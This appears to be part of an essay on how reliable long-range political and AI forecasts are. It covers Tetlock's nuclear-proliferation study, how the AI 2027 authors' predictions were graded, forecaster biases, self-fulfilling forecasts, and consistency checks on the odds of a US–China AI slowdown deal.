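### Political forecasts over 25 years

A slowdown is a political event as much as a technical one, and forecasts of political events decades ahead are rarely scored. The main exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power after a test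 explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a formula that was given in advance the rate at which countries would go nuclear. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

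This is evidence that some long-range political forecasts contain information. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, welcomes it as a systematic assessment in a field where people tend to pick out one especially good or bad prediction. But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered for roughly one country a minute. The five cases in the 25-year nuclear questions in which a country went nuclear come from only three countries, since Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was placid.

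Their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports a slightly different measure: how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, the figure was 97 percent for specialists and 89 percent for others. These results are remarkable, but they measure ranking. A forecaster could know that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power without knowing whether Pakistan's chance was 30 or 60 percent. A slowdown is a single case with nothing to rank it against, so the forecast consists entirely of the exact percentage.

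It is debatable whether a slowdown is more like a nuclear programme or a border change. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and enrichment plants, that specialists know how to interpret. A border can move after one negotiation, war or referendum. A US–China deal would depend on bargaining between a few leaders, so it looks more like the border questions, where specialists had no advantage. Compliance with a deal might be more like the nuclear questions.

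The study's forecasts of nuclear war are the closest parallel to forecasts of AI catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation specialists rated the use of a nuclear weapon in combat as less likely than the others did.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war came, so the specialists have scored better so far, at 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because a sudden disaster will always damage the reputation of whichever group had dismissed it most firmly. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such events because it penalizes tiny probabilities more heavily. The specialists' better record also can't settle the long-range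 question, because the two groups' 50- and 100-year forecasts are nearly the same.

People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher odds of war over every time range, and the link was strongest for the 100-year forecasts. AI forecasters also have no past cases to count, and their estimates may be based on a general theory of how AI systems or great powers behave.

### The record of *AI 2027*'s authors

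Kokotajlo, one of the people who published odds for Plan A, wrote a blog post in 2021 predicting what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The post was wrong about chip export controls, propaganda and the board game Diplomacy, and the first two depend on how governments or the public behave.

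*AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, and its authors have scored them twice. They compare how far each quantity has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by that date. A score of 1 means it is moving as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI systems solving 85 percent of a set of real software problems by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

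The total depends on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally would have given a pace of 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. The graders instead averaged by category, which made their own scenario look worse, so they evidently didn't choose the method to favor themselves. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027.

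That is a good record for a scenario that many readers thought wild. Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions from the public. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on the same software test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

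The forecasts have been less accurate on politics. In the "China Wakes Up" section of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power in mid-2026. The August update counts this as a miss. The largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the authors now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it. Both forecasts put people's reaction to AI too early. Two errors are too few to show a pattern, but if the authors do overestimate how quickly governments respond, their odds of a deal may be too high.

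Pace is also different from calibration. A scenario gives each event a date but no probability, so its dates can be too early or too late, but it can't be well or badly calibrated. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the authors gave the specific goals of their fictional AI system perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. If such details turned out to be wrong, that would therefore not count against the authors.

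Since August 2026, the group's forecasts of AI milestones have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. This makes them clearer, because only some authors had previously assumed no slowdown. Under this condition, a slowdown deal in 2028 would void the forecasts rather than prove them wrong.

### Who answers, and what moves their numbers

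People who have thought about a slowdown are more likely to publish odds for one. As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a deal at 15 percent and the rest put it at 5 percent. The true average is 7 percent. If the more hopeful group is three times as likely to answer a survey, it makes up 43 percent of the answers, and the average rises to 9.3 percent while the median stays at 5. This suggests that this kind of bias matters less than the gap between 3 and 15 percent among people who did answer.

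The absence of some experts from these estimates may matter more. The odds for Plan A come from five people who helped to write it, and the AI Futures Project says in its August update, "We aren't China experts". Diplomats and Chinese officials know more about China's side of the bargain. They might give lower odds because they know the obstacles, or higher ones because they have seen agreements that outsiders thought impossible.

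Forecasters who know one another also tend to move towards their group's usual view. This makes the group look more certain than its evidence allows, though it doesn't generally raise or lower the odds they give to a deal. In the August update, for example, Kokotajlo wanted to estimate when AI will automate programming, so he needed to know how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that this help doubled about every 3.6 months. He used five months, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, whom he respects. Deferring may well have improved his estimate, but it also means that three similar forecasts represent fewer than three independent opinions.

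The tournament's scoring method would reward experts for predicting other people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that the five domain experts who did this best gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.24 percent chance, compared with 3 percent for all the domain experts. Counting only those five would cut the experts' estimate by a factor of about twelve, based on five people's skill at predicting their colleagues' forecasts.

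Published estimates also influence later ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that they might be wrong. Using the best available estimate is sensible, but readers who see the same number in several reports can mistake repetition for confirmation. Forecasters who have seen the published range of 5 to 20 percent for an agreed slowdown will also anchor on it and hesitate to say 1 percent or 50 percent.

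Modellers can also anchor on their own earlier views. The August update says its modellers may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to set the inputs before looking at the results, but disclosed that Lifland had seen some results first. Three ways of extrapolating gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be.

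People may overstate very small probabilities. Someone who privately gives a deal half a percent may write 3 or 5 percent, because half a percent sounds dogmatic. This raises the stated odds of a deal and of catastrophe alike. The scale in Tetlock's study instead pushed small probabilities down. It offered nothing between 0 and 10 percent, and Tetlock told participants to answer zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero.

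It is hard to show that career incentives distort experts' forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that experts would exaggerate the dangers they study, because those dangers make their work important, but the results pointed the other way. Proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other people did, and both groups' forecasts of border changes were on average too low. However, Tetlock had promised his participants anonymity, whereas AI forecasters usually publish under their own names, and some of them raise money, advise governments or work for AI companies. The study therefore offers only modest reassurance about them.

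People whose careers are in AI safety research have an incentive to give a high risk of catastrophe, while employees of AI companies usually have an incentive to give a low one. The incentives for estimating the odds of a deal are more mixed. Campaigners want a deal to seem achievable. But if a treaty never comes, people who expected one look naive and those who doubted it lose nothing, which encourages anyone who wants to be taken seriously in Washington to give low odds. *AI 2040* is subject to both pressures, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

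### Forecasts that change what they describe

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast of what governments will do can affect the outcome, because those governments may read it. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee less than three months after *AI 2040* appeared. If officials take the published odds of a deal seriously, a deal may become more or less likely.

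Low odds could discourage a deal, because a president is unlikely to risk political support for something experts call hopeless. They could also alarm people into working harder for one. The table shows what could happen in a hypothetical case where forecasters can publish either 4 or 15 percent.

| How people react | Real chance if forecasters publish 4% | Real chance if they publish 15% |
|---|---|---|
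| Low odds discourage them | 4% | 15% |
| Low odds provoke effort | 15% | 4% |

In the first row, publishing either forecast makes it correct. A pessimist and an optimist could each publish an accurate number, and choosing between them would mean choosing which outcome to bring about. In the second row, publishing either forecast makes it wrong. If the reaction is gradual, though, there is usually some number in between that stays accurate once published. For example, if the real chance falls steadily from 15 to 4 percent as the published figure rises from 4 to 15, publishing 9.5 percent would leave the real chance at 9.5 percent.

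Recommendations can work in the same way. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", which could become more true if enough people aim for it. Astral Codex Ten gives the plan a more modest purpose, as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, voters can ask whether the result would be as good as Plan A. This could shift policy even if nobody adopts the plan, and the resulting policy might count as "something like" it.

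Nobody knows how large these effects are. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* received a level of attention he would have given about a one in ten chance. But he was disappointed by how little good work it led others to do, and thinks its title made many people fix on the year 2027. A vice president read it, but that doesn't mean it changed his mind, and the administration was still publicly hostile to a slowdown in September 2026. A forecaster can reasonably treat the effect of her own estimate as small, provided she says whether she has included it. Kokotajlo raised his odds of a verified slowdown from 15 to 18 percent after *AI 2040* came out, and it isn't clear whether he thought the report had helped.

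A forecast also can't be tested if it persuades people to avoid the situation it describes. Suppose forecasts of a 75 percent takeover risk in a race persuade governments to avoid the race, and no takeover follows. That outcome would not show that the danger was imaginary, as critics will claim, because the 75 percent applied only if the race went ahead.

### Checks that don't need the final outcome

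Some errors can be found before 2040 by checking whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. The odds of a deal by 2040 can't be lower than the odds of a deal by 2030, and should normally be much higher. If the chance is the same every year, a forecaster who gives 5 percent for the four years from 2027 to 2030 implies an annual chance of about 1.3 percent, or 16 percent over the 14 years to the end of 2040. Two people who say "5 percent by 2030" and "16 percent by 2040" may therefore agree completely. In Tetlock's study, most people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance in the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The annual chance of a deal needn't stay constant, but someone who gives 5 percent for both dates should be able to explain why a deal would be almost impossible in the 2030s.

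Readers can run such consistency tests themselves. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August update noticed that Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month later than his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, which ought to include research. The one-month gap hardly matters, but it shows that the numbers didn't all come from one consistent picture. Tetlock's more accurate specialists were also more consistent, which is some reason to care about consistency, though a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

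Forecasters can test their estimates sooner by using early indicators. An indicator is useful if it is more likely to occur when a deal is coming, and if forecasters give it a date and a probability in advance. A hypothetical example is that American and Chinese inspectors each visit one of the other country's data centres by the end of 2027.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal today | 5% | 15% |
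| Chance that the visits happen | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a deal if they do | 17% | 30% |
| Chance of a deal if they don't | 2% | 5% |

Each column is consistent. For the pessimist, for example, 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 = 5 percent. If the visits happen, the evidence favours the optimist by 2 to 1, and if they don't, it favours the pessimist by 1.33 to 1. That 1.33 to 1 is more than the 1.12 to 1 she would gain from the absence of a deal, and she would get it years earlier. Several indicators like this could separate the two forecasters in a reasonable time, as long as they don't all depend on the same summit.

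Forecasters already check their predictions about technology. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* lists what its authors will watch, including company revenues, AI's effect on the speed of research and the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Nothing on the list concerns diplomacy or law. One reader of the August update asked for equally regular forecasts about policy, calling it "half the battle". *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an example of a public check. Its author had predicted with 80 percent confidence that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, and by August judged that the prediction had already failed. One such failure doesn't show poor calibration, since one in five predictions made with 80 percent confidence should fail.

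Revisions are informative if forecasters keep a record of their old estimates. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. It had moved to 2030 when Lifland spoke to AXRP, and had returned to late 2028 by August 2026. Movement in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction could have predicted her next revision and should already have made it.

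The total amount of movement can also be checked. If a forecaster uses new evidence properly, the revisions are unpredictable, and their squares should add up on average to p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known, where p is the starting probability. For a deal that starts at 15 percent, this is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Kokotajlo's change from 15 to 18 percent contributed 0.03², or 0.0009, less than 1 percent of that total. Four swings between 10 and 30 percent would add up to 0.16 before the outcome was known, and the forecaster would probably be overreacting to the news. Because the rule holds only on average, it is more useful for detecting a habit across many forecasts than for judging a single one.

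Finally, a range is more useful when it comes with reasons. The published range of 3 to 15 percent for Plan A shows how much five people disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. The forecasts of AI milestones are more informative. Brendan Halstead, another author of *AI 2040*, writes in the August update that the group's model gave a 70 percent chance of automated programming by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident because the model leaves things out, so he lowered it to 60 percent. A reader who disagrees with him about the omissions can undo that adjustment.

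A forecaster could do the same for a slowdown. She might estimate 10 percent, with a reasonable range of 4 to 20, and say the main uncertainty is whether China would respond to American limits on AI research. She could promise to move to 20 percent if China responded within a year of the limits passing, and to 4 percent if it didn't. If Congress passed the limits and China didn't respond within a year, readers could check whether she lowered her estimate to 4 percent, though this wouldn't test the original 10 percent.
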